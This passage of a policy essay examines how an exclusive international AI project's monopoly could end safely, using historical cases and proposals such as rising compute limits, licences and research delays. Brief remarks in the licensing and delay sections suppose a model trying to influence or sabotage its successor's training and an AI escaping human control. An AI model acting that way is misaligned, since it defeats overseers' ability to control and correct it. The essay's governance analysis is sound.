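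Outsiders would have plenty of general text and could keep collecting data from customers who used their permitted models, but they would lack data on how people use much stronger systems. ronbodkin cites an argument by Tom Reed that, outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If that is right, the body would have this data. Unless it had shared the data, outsiders would have to release their new models widely before they could improve them much further, which would add months however much compute they had.

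### How many actors could do it

The number of outsiders able to match the body would depend mainly on how far it had advanced the frontier.

The table estimates this for the slow case, in which the world has about 90 million H100-equivalents after five years. It assumes an outsider knows the body's methods, uses a fifth of its chips for a single training run and finishes it in a hundred days. The last column divides the world's chips evenly, so it is an upper limit.

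| Body's largest training run | Chips needed for the run | Chips the outsider must own | Maximum number of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 500,000 | 180 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1 million | 5 million | 18 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10 million | 50 million | 1 |

The first row is roughly the scale of GPT-4, where MAGIC's researchers would begin. If they stopped there, almost any serious organisation could get enough chips, and staff would be the main limit. At 10^27 FLOP, where Forethought would set its initial limit for outsiders, dozens of companies and governments might have enough chips.

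At 10^28 FLOP, only the biggest owners would have enough chips for a project. If today's shares held, Google would have enough for about four such projects, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle for about two each on average. China would have enough for one if its companies pooled their chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could rent what they needed, but largely from the same American owners. Staff would also limit the number of projects, so perhaps five to ten could match the body within a year.

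No single outsider could match a run of 10^29 FLOP on these assumptions. If an outsider used half its chips for six months, it would need about 11 million chips, which Google and perhaps one or two others would have. If outsiders' methods were a tenth as efficient as the body's, each would need ten times as many chips.

Outsiders that trained on the outputs of the body's models might reach its frontier with fewer chips than the table suggests. Epoch AI points out that such shortcuts narrow a gap only if they help the weaker company more than the stronger one. If the body's model weights leaked, the table would still apply to anyone who wanted to train a better model.

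In Gan's scenario, three companies together create a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Faster progress after a one-year pause lowers that hazard to about 1.21. If each company contributed equally, a fourth that made the same advance would add about 0.40, more than twice that reduction.

The speed of an explosion also affects how many projects would be going through one at once. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If outsiders were similarly spaced after opening and an explosion took two weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second began. The main danger would then be that one project gained control over all the others, and the body might well be that project because of its head start. If an explosion took most of a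 year, several projects' explosions would overlap. Each project would have time to react to the others but would also be under pressure to cut its safety testing short.

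## What happened when restrictions on other technologies ended

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had jumped suddenly after a ban ended, and concluded in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* that there were none. If bans usually led to such jumps, there should be many examples. But when governments have lifted legal restrictions outright, a burst of activity has often followed within a year or two.

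### A search through several hundred graphs

Heninger used one collection of 135 entries that mostly track the cost and production of a technology over time, and another of 21 case studies that mostly track record performance. Heninger looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When a graph had that shape, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. Inputs were anything the technology depended on heavily, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures.

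The land speed record was the closest match. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and drivers made little progress until 1963. The Second World War had turned industry to other work but had also led engineers to develop the jet engine. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and drivers then raised it very quickly for two years. They did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again. Heninger found no other case in which growth sped up after a pause with an outside cause, and gave this one limited weight because so few people spent money on the record. If more had been at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier.

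The graph of progress in optical fibre looks most like the predicted jump, but the pause in it had a technical cause. Most new generations of fibre needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once and so arrived late. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast, as physicists ran out of improvements to one design and moved to another.

Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became more efficient in those years, and foreign producers kept making alcohol, so American producers might have been able to make it much more cheaply once the ban ended. Heninger found no comparable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. This evidence is weak because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

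One of Heninger's explanations is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed under strict guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the suspension. Heninger also cites research that found about 40% of the policies in close American state referendums were still in force a century later. If AI development were paused and governments ever allowed it to resume, Heninger thinks it would more likely continue at a similar or slower pace than jump.

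### What critics of the survey said

Only some of the survey's several hundred graphs are relevant cases. Many show a pause followed by similar or slower growth, but Heninger does not say how many of those pauses had outside causes. A critic in the discussion of the survey argued that the world has hardly ever paused a technology of strategic importance. If so, the lack of examples is weak evidence about what would follow such a pause. Another participant suggested looking for more cases among inputs that became cheap when their patents expired.

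Heninger also looked for a return to the old trend, but a jump could be dangerous without one. A year of very fast progress could leave developers too little time for testing, even if their models stayed weaker than they would have been without the ban. If a jump doesn't have to return to the old trend, the land speed record is a clear example of one.

Critics objected most strongly to the comparison with AI. Most of the technologies in the survey advanced through research on the technology itself. Engineers had to invent the next fibre or accelerator, so they had nothing to catch up on after a pause. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep improving during a ban. Once the ban ended, developers could train stronger models without first inventing anything. Critics pointed out that AI researchers have often beaten earlier results soon after new hardware let them run methods that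 had needed too much computation. The land speed record supports this objection, because drivers were waiting for an engine that other people were developing. AI Impacts had set much the same standard, that a good parallel should have an input that grows as training compute does and a pause that comes from outside.

The objection is weaker if proven methods, data and experienced staff matter as much as chips, because AI then has more in common with fibre and accelerators. Heninger adds that AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, whereas builders of fast cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines. A ban on AI would therefore slow progress in chips. But most AI chips are used for work that would stay legal under a ban on frontier training, so this reply is weaker for an exclusive phase than for a complete halt.

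People rarely expect a technology to return fully to its old trend once restrictions end, and nuclear power is an example. American reactors were becoming cheaper to build in the 1960s until tighter safety rules helped to reverse the decline. People who want looser rules hope to cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s, whereas extending the old trend to the present would mean a fall by a factor of a million. A critic replied that the cost of materials alone rules out a millionfold fall, but that some catch-up would still be likely. The critic expected the industry to grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and faster after that.

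Heninger mainly measured performance and cost. A different test is to look at cases where governments restricted an activity by law or agreement and the restriction then ended. Useful points of comparison are whether inputs accumulated during the restriction, whether people expected it to end, how many actors acted when it did, and whether output rose above the old trend or only returned to it.

### Battleships after 1936

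In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets and, with some exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years. They later extended the pause to the end of 1936. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, so the other navies had two years to prepare.

Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and three more later that year. The United States and Japan each began one, and Japan's was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. None of the three navies had started a battleship in more than a decade, so seven in one year was a sharp increase. But it did not exceed the earlier arms race, since in 1921 the United States alone had fifteen battleships and battlecruisers under construction.

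By the time the limits ended, engineers had better engines and far better aircraft, but the specialised industries that supplied battleships had shrunk for lack of orders. Britain could make so little heavy armour that it bought some from Czechoslovakia, and its first new battleship did not enter service until late 1940. Navies could order ships immediately, but the factories had to recover before they could finish them.

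One of Heninger's critics thought aircraft carriers were a better measure than battleships, because naval aircraft had improved so much during the treaty years. By the critic's count, American carrier strength grew about eightfold by 1945, if a small escort carrier counts as three-tenths of a full-sized one. Heninger then examined figures for the total tonnage of many navies, but decided not to trust them after consulting a writer on naval history. The figures counted support vessels along with warships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. They seemed to show a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers.

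The naval writer also objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945, with or without the treaties. This objection seems right. It also applies in part to the battleships of 1937, because governments ordered them partly out of fear of Germany and Japan. The naval case therefore shows that states will use a new freedom at once when they feel threatened, but we cannot tell from it how much of the building was due to the end of the limits.

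### American television after the licence freeze

Television is a cleaner case, because no war or arms race drove the companies that were waiting. On 30 September 1948, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped considering applications for new television stations because it had come to doubt its plan for assigning channels to cities. According to Time's *Rest Cure*, 37 stations were then on the air, another 87 had permits and could still be built, and 303 applications had to wait.

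The freeze resembles an exclusive phase more closely than the other cases do, because existing broadcasters kept operating and their success added to what newcomers could later use. According to the FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953), Americans had more than 18 million television sets by mid-1952, whose owners were potential viewers for new stations. Television revenues more than doubled in 1951, to $236 million, and the industry made its first profit, of $42 million. Pending applications from companies waiting to enter also rose, from 338 in mid-1949 to 716 in mid-1952.

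Everyone expected the freeze to end, but the expected date kept moving back. The FCC's chairman first spoke of three to nine months. Early in 1951, the chairman still hoped to grant licences before the freeze's third anniversary (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1951). It ended in April 1952, after three and a half years (Time, *TV Thaw*). The figures below come from the FCC's *20th Annual Report* (1955).

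| Year to 30 June | New commercial permits | Commercial stations on the air | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 15 | 69 | – |
| 1950 | 0 | 104 | 35 |
| 1951 | 0 | 107 | 3 |
| 1952 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| 1953 | 381 | 198 | 90 |
| 1954 | 174 | 402 | 204 |

Companies moved faster than specialists had predicted. Television Digest (1953), a trade newsletter, had expected the FCC to authorise only 25 to 50 new stations by the end of 1952. It authorised 175, but only 17 of them were broadcasting by then because the companies still had to build the rest. Most of the increase in output came in the second year, when companies added nearly six times as many stations as in the year to mid-1950.

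The actual total of 402 stations in mid-1954 was above the old trend if the trend is extended linearly, but below it if extended exponentially. If companies had kept adding 35 stations a year after mid-1950, there would have been 244 by mid-1954. If the number had kept growing by 51% a year, there would have been about 537. Neither projection is very reliable, because the stations of 1949 and 1950 came from permits issued before the freeze, and the growing queue of applicants suggests that companies would have built more without the freeze.

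When the FCC lifted the freeze, it also opened a new band of ultra-high frequencies (UHF), and its new plan provided 2,053 channel assignments, compared with about 400 in the old one. Of the 402 stations in mid-1954, 137 used the new band. The other 265 used the older VHF band, close to the total of 244 stations that steady growth would have produced. So a large part of the jump came from the new channels, not just from the backlog of applications.

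Some of the expansion did not last. By mid-1954 the FCC had cancelled 87 of the commercial permits it had granted since the freeze, and applications for new stations had fallen from 655 in one year to 106 in the next. About two years after the peak of the rush, Time reported 496 commercial stations. According to Broadcasting (1960), there were 530 in June 1960, but only 78 used UHF. Many companies had evidently rushed into UHF when the band could not support them.

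The rules that replaced the freeze also slowed the rush. The FCC gave priority to cities without television and held hearings when several companies wanted the same channel. In mid-1954, 186 of the 200 commercial applications still pending were tied up in hearings.

Radio had followed a similar course a few years earlier. There were 1,056 AM stations when the government lifted its wartime freeze on radio construction in 1945, according to Television Digest (1953). The FCC had authorised 1,795 by mid-1947 and 2,420 by mid-1952. The total therefore rose more in about two years after the freeze than in the following five.

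### Nuclear tests after the moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty required them to maintain the pause. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later.

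The three countries carried out about 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when they hurried to finish tests before the moratorium. After two years with none, they carried out about 69 in 1961, nearly all of them Soviet, and 177 in 1962, about 50% more than the previous record. But the average from 1959 to 1962 was about 62 tests a year, slightly more than in 1957 and far fewer than in 1958. The burst therefore made up for the lost testing if 1957 was a normal year, but if testing would otherwise have continued at the 1958 pace, the four-year total was about half of what it would have been.

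Weapons laboratories had kept working throughout the moratorium and had accumulated designs they could not test. Both sides knew that the moratorium might end, but only the Soviet Union knew when, and it had prepared in secret to resume testing. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November 1961, including one of a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as any before it. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

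This gave the first mover a head start of several months, even though the other side had comparable laboratories and far more testing experience. An outsider that secretly prepared for the end of an exclusive phase might gain a similar lead over those that waited for the official date. The burst was brief. In 1963 the three countries carried out only about 47 tests and agreed to ban all but underground ones.

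### Warheads after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Astral Codex Ten treats the treaty's expiry as a warning of how an AI agreement might collapse. The expiry may also become a good test of how quickly states use capacity that a treaty has kept idle.

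Much of that capacity consists of finished weapons. American land-based missiles carry one warhead each but were designed for three, as The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* explains. Analysts cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* warned that each country could load hundreds more warheads onto existing missiles within a few years. Developers outside the AI project could similarly switch chips from serving customers to frontier training.

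Both governments knew in advance when the treaty would expire, because they had extended it in 2021 by five years, the most its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, then proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the main limits for another year. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

Even so, neither country seems to have planned for a rapid build-up. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that both designed their modernisation programmes assuming the other would stay within the limits. It predicts that mistrust and worst-case thinking will take over now that no agreement exists. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told senators that a one-year extension would have given the United States time to prepare without facing a rapid Russian build-up. The country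 that moves first might gain most, as it did in 1961.

The treaty restrained only two countries, and it ended less than a year ago, so it is too early to judge their output. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, so any large and lasting increase would break with the long-term trend rather than return to it.

### From stations and warships to AI

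Output rose quickly in all three completed cases. This does not contradict Heninger's survey, which mostly tracked how good or cheap a technology was, while the later cases mostly count how much people did with it. Lifting a ban can greatly increase activity without improving the technology much. For example, most of the new television stations in 1954 gave more towns what larger cities already had.

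For AI, that would mean many outsiders reaching capabilities that the body already had, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. There is better historical evidence for this kind of jump than for one that takes outsiders far beyond the frontier. But the two are harder to separate in AI, because a larger training run usually produces a more capable model. The Soviet bomb of 1961 shows that a rush of activity can also break records when the designs are ready.

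The cases also suggest that a jump depends on the scarcest input, not the total stock. New television stations had viewers, money and equipment available, while British shipyards lacked armour. Outsiders with millions of chips might be similarly limited if they had few people who had recently trained a large model, and their jump would then be slower than their chips alone would allow.

We cannot estimate the probability of a jump after an exclusive phase from these few examples. In each one, a restriction ended clearly and people badly wanted what it had held back. The examples leave out bans that governments never lifted, or lifted so gradually that nobody noticed. Rivalry between states also explains much of the building and testing. Opening frontier AI would probably involve the same mixture of commercial demand and military fear, so the cases are relevant, but they do not show how large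 either effect would be on its own.

AI might speed up its own development, which none of these technologies did. Battleships did not help design later battleships, and each new television station left one fewer profitable channel for the next company. The television boom faded within a few years for that reason, with only 34 stations added between Time's count of 496 and June 1960. After frontier AI development opened, each stronger model might help researchers build the next, so progress could speed up when a historical boom would have slowed down. If AI systems still did little of the research when development opened, the earlier cases would be a reasonable guide to the first year or two. If the systems could already do most of it, predictions based on those cases would probably understate the jump.

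## How opening could be made gradual

A sudden jump requires a limit that ends suddenly, so AI Impacts advises anyone designing a limit on training to decide in advance when it will end and what will follow. It prefers a limit that rises gradually to one that expires. Several other rules could slow development in the first years after opening. Most come from proposals to slow companies already at the frontier, and nobody has tried them at the end of an international monopoly.

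### Raising the limit in steps

Under a rising limit, outsiders may train larger models each year, up to a size that a regulator sets. Suppose that on opening day an outsider has an overhang of O orders of magnitude of training compute. Its stock of compute then grows by g orders of magnitude a year and the limit rises by r. The gap shrinks by r − g each year, so

years until the overhang is gone = O / (r − g)

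The table shows three cases for an overhang of two orders of magnitude. The numbers are illustrative.

| Yearly rise in the limit (r) | Yearly growth of the stock (g) | Years until the overhang is gone | Growth of the limit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (5.6×) | 0.5 (3.2×) | 8 | 1,000,000× |
| 1.5 (32×) | 0.5 (3.2×) | 2 | 1,000× |
| 0.75 (5.6×) | 0 | 2.7 | 100× |

Raising the limit quickly removes the overhang sooner but comes close to causing the jump that the schedule is meant to prevent. According to research cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. A limit that rose by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year would let training compute grow two and a half times as fast. A rise of 0.75 is only a quarter faster than the old trend, but the limit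 would have to be enforced for eight years. At the old pace, removing the overhang would take 20 years, and if the limit rose no faster than the stock grew, the overhang would never shrink.

The third case is much easier because the stock has stopped growing. So limits on chip production, like those MIRI proposes, would help most if they stayed in force while the training limit rose, instead of ending when the ban does.

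A low limit during the exclusive phase lengthens the schedule for raising it afterward. Under MAGIC's limit, a company with 100,000 H100s would start with an overhang of nearly three orders of magnitude, which five years of slow hardware growth would increase to about 3.6 orders of magnitude. If the limit then rose by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year and hardware kept growing slowly, the overhang would last about six years. If investors returned and the company's hardware stock grew as fast as such stocks do today, the overhang would last about ten years.

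Better methods also restrict how fast a regulator can raise the FLOP limit. If they triple efficiency each year, they add almost half an order of magnitude a year to what a developer gets from the same computation. A regulator who wanted effective compute to rise by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year could then raise the limit by only about 0.27. If the stock of chips was growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the overhang would keep growing even as the limit rose.

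The regulator must therefore track methods as well as the size of each large training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the limit using broad capability tests. If a model matched the best earlier score with less compute, the panel would adjust the limit. The limit would include a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

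Supervisors could have many models to oversee. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Both forecasts assume no ban. After an exclusive phase, supervisors would probably be busiest at the start, when many companies could afford the largest legal training run, and less busy as the limit rose beyond what most could afford.

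The size of each step matters too. A limit that rises by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year could go up tenfold every sixteen months or 1.8-fold every four months. Smaller steps make each new model more like the last. But a large training run can take a hundred days, so with four-month steps regulators would have only a few weeks to study the results before the next increase.

The main objection to any compute limit is that it treats careful and careless developers alike. A limit also keeps many companies at the same level, waiting for it to be raised, which repeats on a smaller scale the crowding Ord warns about.

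### A limit that responds to evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a rule that, unlike a schedule written years ahead, can take account of what people learn along the way. In the paper's model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting while evidence comes in. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. A company controls the technology and knows at least as much about it as the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more if the technology turns out well or suffers less if it turns out badly.

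The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has, and uses that path as a cap. The company may go as far as the cap without paying a tax or penalty, but no further. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news, but it never falls. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

They prove that no other rule gives a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. A company that likes risk will usually go right up to the cap, which gives the regulator the result it would have chosen itself. If the company holds back, it must have a private reason to think waiting is worthwhile, and a more cautious society would want it to wait too. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to develop safeguards. An earlier paper, *Robust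 Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), found that the best rules resemble regulatory sandboxes, which let companies experiment freely within set bounds.

Their second result applies if the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, because no new rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. This is useful for an opening because companies will ignore a schedule that they expect the regulator to abandon.

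However, the model has only one company. After opening, a developer that had privately learned something alarming might still go up to the cap for fear that its rivals would. The cap would hold, but society would lose the benefit of the developer's caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator wants what society wants, which may not be true of a body that profits from its monopoly. Their model doesn't include an overhang that grows while the cap is in place, so they do not consider what happens if the cap fails when the overhang is large. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them.

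### Licences tied to safety evidence

Governments could instead require each developer to show that its next step is safe before taking it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal checkpoints at which a central project must present an affirmative safety case, an argument backed by evidence that it is safe to continue. After opening, outside developers could face the same checkpoints.

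The AI Futures Project describes a version with a numerical limit. Outside assessors would have the same access as a company's employees, much as the evaluation group METR already has at Anthropic. They would estimate the existential risk the company would create over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a cap, such as 1% a month. That is far higher than the risk other industries accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

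Unlike a cap on compute, a cap on risk rewards developers for good behaviour. A developer that caught its model trying to influence its successor's training would have a reason to withdraw the model. A developer that chose a safer but less efficient design could move faster. Developers would also slow down most when the danger was greatest.

Besides checking how many chips a company was using, the assessors would have to examine its test results, its security and its plans for the next model, and predict what could go wrong if that model was more capable than expected. The body's experience could guide them only until outsiders reached its frontier.

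The biggest weakness of licensing is how much it depends on judgement. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable estimates, and warns that a government could use vague standards to punish a company it disliked. An exclusive body would have its own conflict of interest, since finding an applicant unsafe would remove a competitor. It could give the assessors evidence, but it should not choose them. Licences also make the timing of an opening hard to predict. Gan points out that a cap on risk lets delays vary, while rules that fix how developers divide their compute make the dates more predictable but let the risk vary.

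### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

One such rule, using the AI Futures Project's example figures, would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for work on stronger models. After opening, outsiders could keep their chips and revenue but could not immediately switch most of those chips to frontier research.

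Auditors inside each company would check how it used its computing power. They would also have to check that "customers" were not doing research on the company's behalf. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from training on customer data or buying data generated by other companies' AI systems.

Deciding what counts as safety research is harder, because most research improves both safety and capability. The proposed solution would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their strongest models. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

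A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as the stock of chips grows. Suppose a company used half of its chips for research on stronger models before the ban, and its stock has since grown a hundredfold. Using 5% of the new stock for that research would give it ten times its old research compute. If the stock had grown only 4.5-fold, as in the slow five-year case, 5% would be less than half of the old amount. Minimum shares could therefore be enough for a small overhang, but for a large one the research share would have to start well below 1%.

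A 2026 report from IFP, an American think tank, proposes making such reallocation conditional. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and would encourage companies that cross those thresholds to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or safety work. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development could accept this rule because they expect it to apply rarely. But a large overhang would shorten the time between crossing a threshold and suffering the consequences, so the thresholds would need a wide safety margin.

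### Delaying the use of new models for research

A waiting period before developers may use a new model for AI research could also apply after opening. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months, whereas Gould and Bostock modelled 60 days. Developers could still release the model to customers at once, so the public would usually see it before it helped build the next one. A misaligned model would also have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage its successor. The rule slows development most when AI is doing a lot of the research, so it would have little effect if an intelligence explosion turned out to be impossible.

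Auditors would have to look at what AI systems were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. That seems feasible with practice, but companies could exploit the exceptions for safety research and testing.

The rule would also have a gap after an exclusive phase. If the waiting period started when a model finished training, outsiders could immediately use any model that the body had trained more than nine months earlier, provided the body sold access to it. Some of those models might be far better than anything outsiders had used for research. The rule would have to cover the body's models too, perhaps by limiting the capability of research tools instead of their age. Even then, it would not stop a company from using its stored chips for a much larger training run, so it would work best with a rising training limit.

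### Admitting developers in sequence

A regulator could also admit developers to the frontier one or two at a time. Forethought's draft treaty could provide a mechanism, since it already lets the project approve individual training runs above the limit. The first approvals could go to developers with good security and safety records, and later applicants could learn from what went wrong.

The benefit depends on how much later projects learn from earlier ones. In the earlier example of ten projects that each run a 5% risk of losing control, the chance of at least one failure would fall from about 40% to about 26% if lessons from the first two halved the risk for the other eight. This assumes that the first failures are small enough to learn from.

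Inspectors would need to know who was really behind each project. A company still waiting for a licence could rent its chips to one that had a licence, or several could pool their chips through a new firm. Records of who owned and rented large clusters would help reveal such arrangements.

The greatest difficulty is that early places in the sequence could be extremely valuable. If a short lead can become a lasting one, each great power would want its own company to go first, and a power that expected to wait might leave the agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A avoids this problem by letting dozens of companies advance together. Admitting companies from rival powers together in small groups might be a workable compromise, though it would bring back some of the competition that the sequence was supposed to reduce.

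### Access to the body's own models

Outsiders would have less reason to train rival models if they could use the body's models cheaply. A bank or hospital wants a model that does its work well and usually doesn't care who trained it. If the body charged little more than its costs, a new developer would also struggle to recover the cost of a frontier training run. Some of the stored chips might then keep serving customers after opening because that was their best use.

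The threat of losing access could also help enforce the rules. Under Forethought's draft, a non-member country that broke the training limit or attacked a member could lose access to the models, along with other trade in AI.

But wide access spreads knowledge, above all through distillation. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's recent progress to distilling American models and using methods Americans discovered. The body would have to watch for customers who collect answers on a large scale, possibly through many small accounts, without spying on everyone else. Selling access only shortly before opening, rather than for years, would reduce copying but give society less time to get used to the models.

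Cheap access is also unlikely to satisfy governments that fear dependence. Forethought cites Airbus, which European governments set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners and which now has most of the market. A state that relied on the body's models for its army or economy would worry about losing them in a dispute. Access would therefore probably deter commercial rivals more than national projects, which might be more dangerous.

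### Preparing defences before opening

The body's lead would give governments time to prepare for capabilities that many actors would soon have. IFP worries that in some fields attackers may benefit from AI before defenders can respond, and recommends investing in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Before each increase in the limit, the body could use its own models to find weaknesses in important software and share the fixes, or to test whether laboratories could detect an engineered virus and develop countermeasures in time.

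This would make it safer for outsiders to reach the body's frontier, but it would help much less with capabilities that nobody had built or with an AI system that escaped human control. Defenders may also need a long time to repair a weakness everywhere after they learn about it, and attackers could learn about it in the meantime.

Inspectors need preparation too. IFP wants the United States to build test sites for monitoring equipment and a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify. According to the AI Futures Project, the American government could slow down its own companies with almost no preparation, but rival countries that had not developed ways to check on each other might at first have to switch off most of their chips. A well-run exclusive phase would leave inspectors with years of practice and records of most large clusters, if at least some of them stayed on after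 it ended.

Each step could depend on progress in defence as well as evidence about the models. The regulator would then have to check whether hospitals, power companies and other operators had installed the fixes. Some never would, so requiring complete protection would keep the field closed permanently.

### Who would enforce a staged opening

All these rules need an enforcer, just as the body is losing the authority to give orders. If it kept developing AI, it would also compete with the companies it supervised. The inspectors would therefore need a separate organisation, with its own budget and legal powers, before the first outsider received a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers several institutions that could share the work, including national regulators, an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and a non-proliferation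 treaty. National regulators would find it easiest to fine a company or close a data centre, while international inspectors could check that governments were not protecting their own companies.

Enforcement could fail under the voting rules in Forethought's draft, which make it much easier to raise the training limit than to enforce it. The project can change the limit, and this is not listed among the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could therefore apparently raise the limit alone. Enforcement does require two-thirds, so the United States could also block action against an American company that broke the new limit. The founding members together hold 67%, only just enough to approve enforcement without anyone else's votes.

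The usual penalties would also weaken as the opening went on. Exclusion from the body's models is a serious threat while the body is the only supplier. Once several licensed developers sell similar models, a company or country that breaks the rules can buy from someone else. Export controls on chips would stay effective longer, because few companies make chips, but they would do little to a developer that already had a large stock.

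Hardware could make enforcement less dependent on anyone's willingness to act. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that have built-in limits on computation and need a licence to run. Inspectors could then prevent a forbidden training run instead of fining the company afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready. Chips sold before the exclusive phase would also lack these mechanisms, although most of those chips would be worn out or outdated after five years.

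Whoever issued the licences would need political support to refuse one. In Forethought's essay on dry tinder, Davidson doubts whether governments would carry out mutual compute destruction. That doubt applies less strongly here, because refusing a licence is a much less drastic step than bombing a data centre. But companies would have spent years waiting for permission to use very valuable chips, and they would lobby their governments at every step.

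### When extension becomes the default

A staged opening can also stall if every step needs new approval, because the old limit stays in force by default when members cannot agree. This is especially likely if the safety standard requires proof that nobody can provide, or if the voting members profit from the monopoly. Under Forethought's proposal, members would receive a share of the project's profits. Bostrom worries that an international body would keep postponing a dangerous step out of caution, and these members would also have a financial reason to postpone it.

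Delay also makes the rest of the opening take longer. In the example where the stock grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and the limit rises by 0.75, a one-year postponement adds 0.5 orders of magnitude to the overhang, which takes another two years to remove. The members would then see a larger potential jump and have a stronger reason to postpone again. If the stock were not growing, a one-year postponement would delay completion by only one year.

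A deadline does not solve the problem without a rule for what happens if it is missed. Forethought's draft sets a deadline for members to agree on definitive arrangements but includes no such rule. If they missed it, the interim monopoly might continue, or some members might declare that it had ended.

The treaty could instead let the limit rise by a small amount each year unless a large majority voted to hold it. It could make each hold expire after a year and require members to state what evidence would allow the next rise. An independent panel, rather than the body itself, could judge whether that evidence existed. Keeping the monopoly would then require a deliberate decision, and outsiders would have less reason to suspect that the opening would never come.

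If the limit rises automatically, it might pass a dangerous level because the members are too divided to stop it. Requiring enough members to approve each rise avoids that risk but lets a minority keep the field closed. The rule could change during the opening. Automatic rises are easiest to defend while outsiders are still below the body's frontier, where people have experience with similar models. Above it, a mistaken rise could do irreversible harm, so the case for requiring approval each time is stronger, even though the monopoly may then last much longer than its founders intended.
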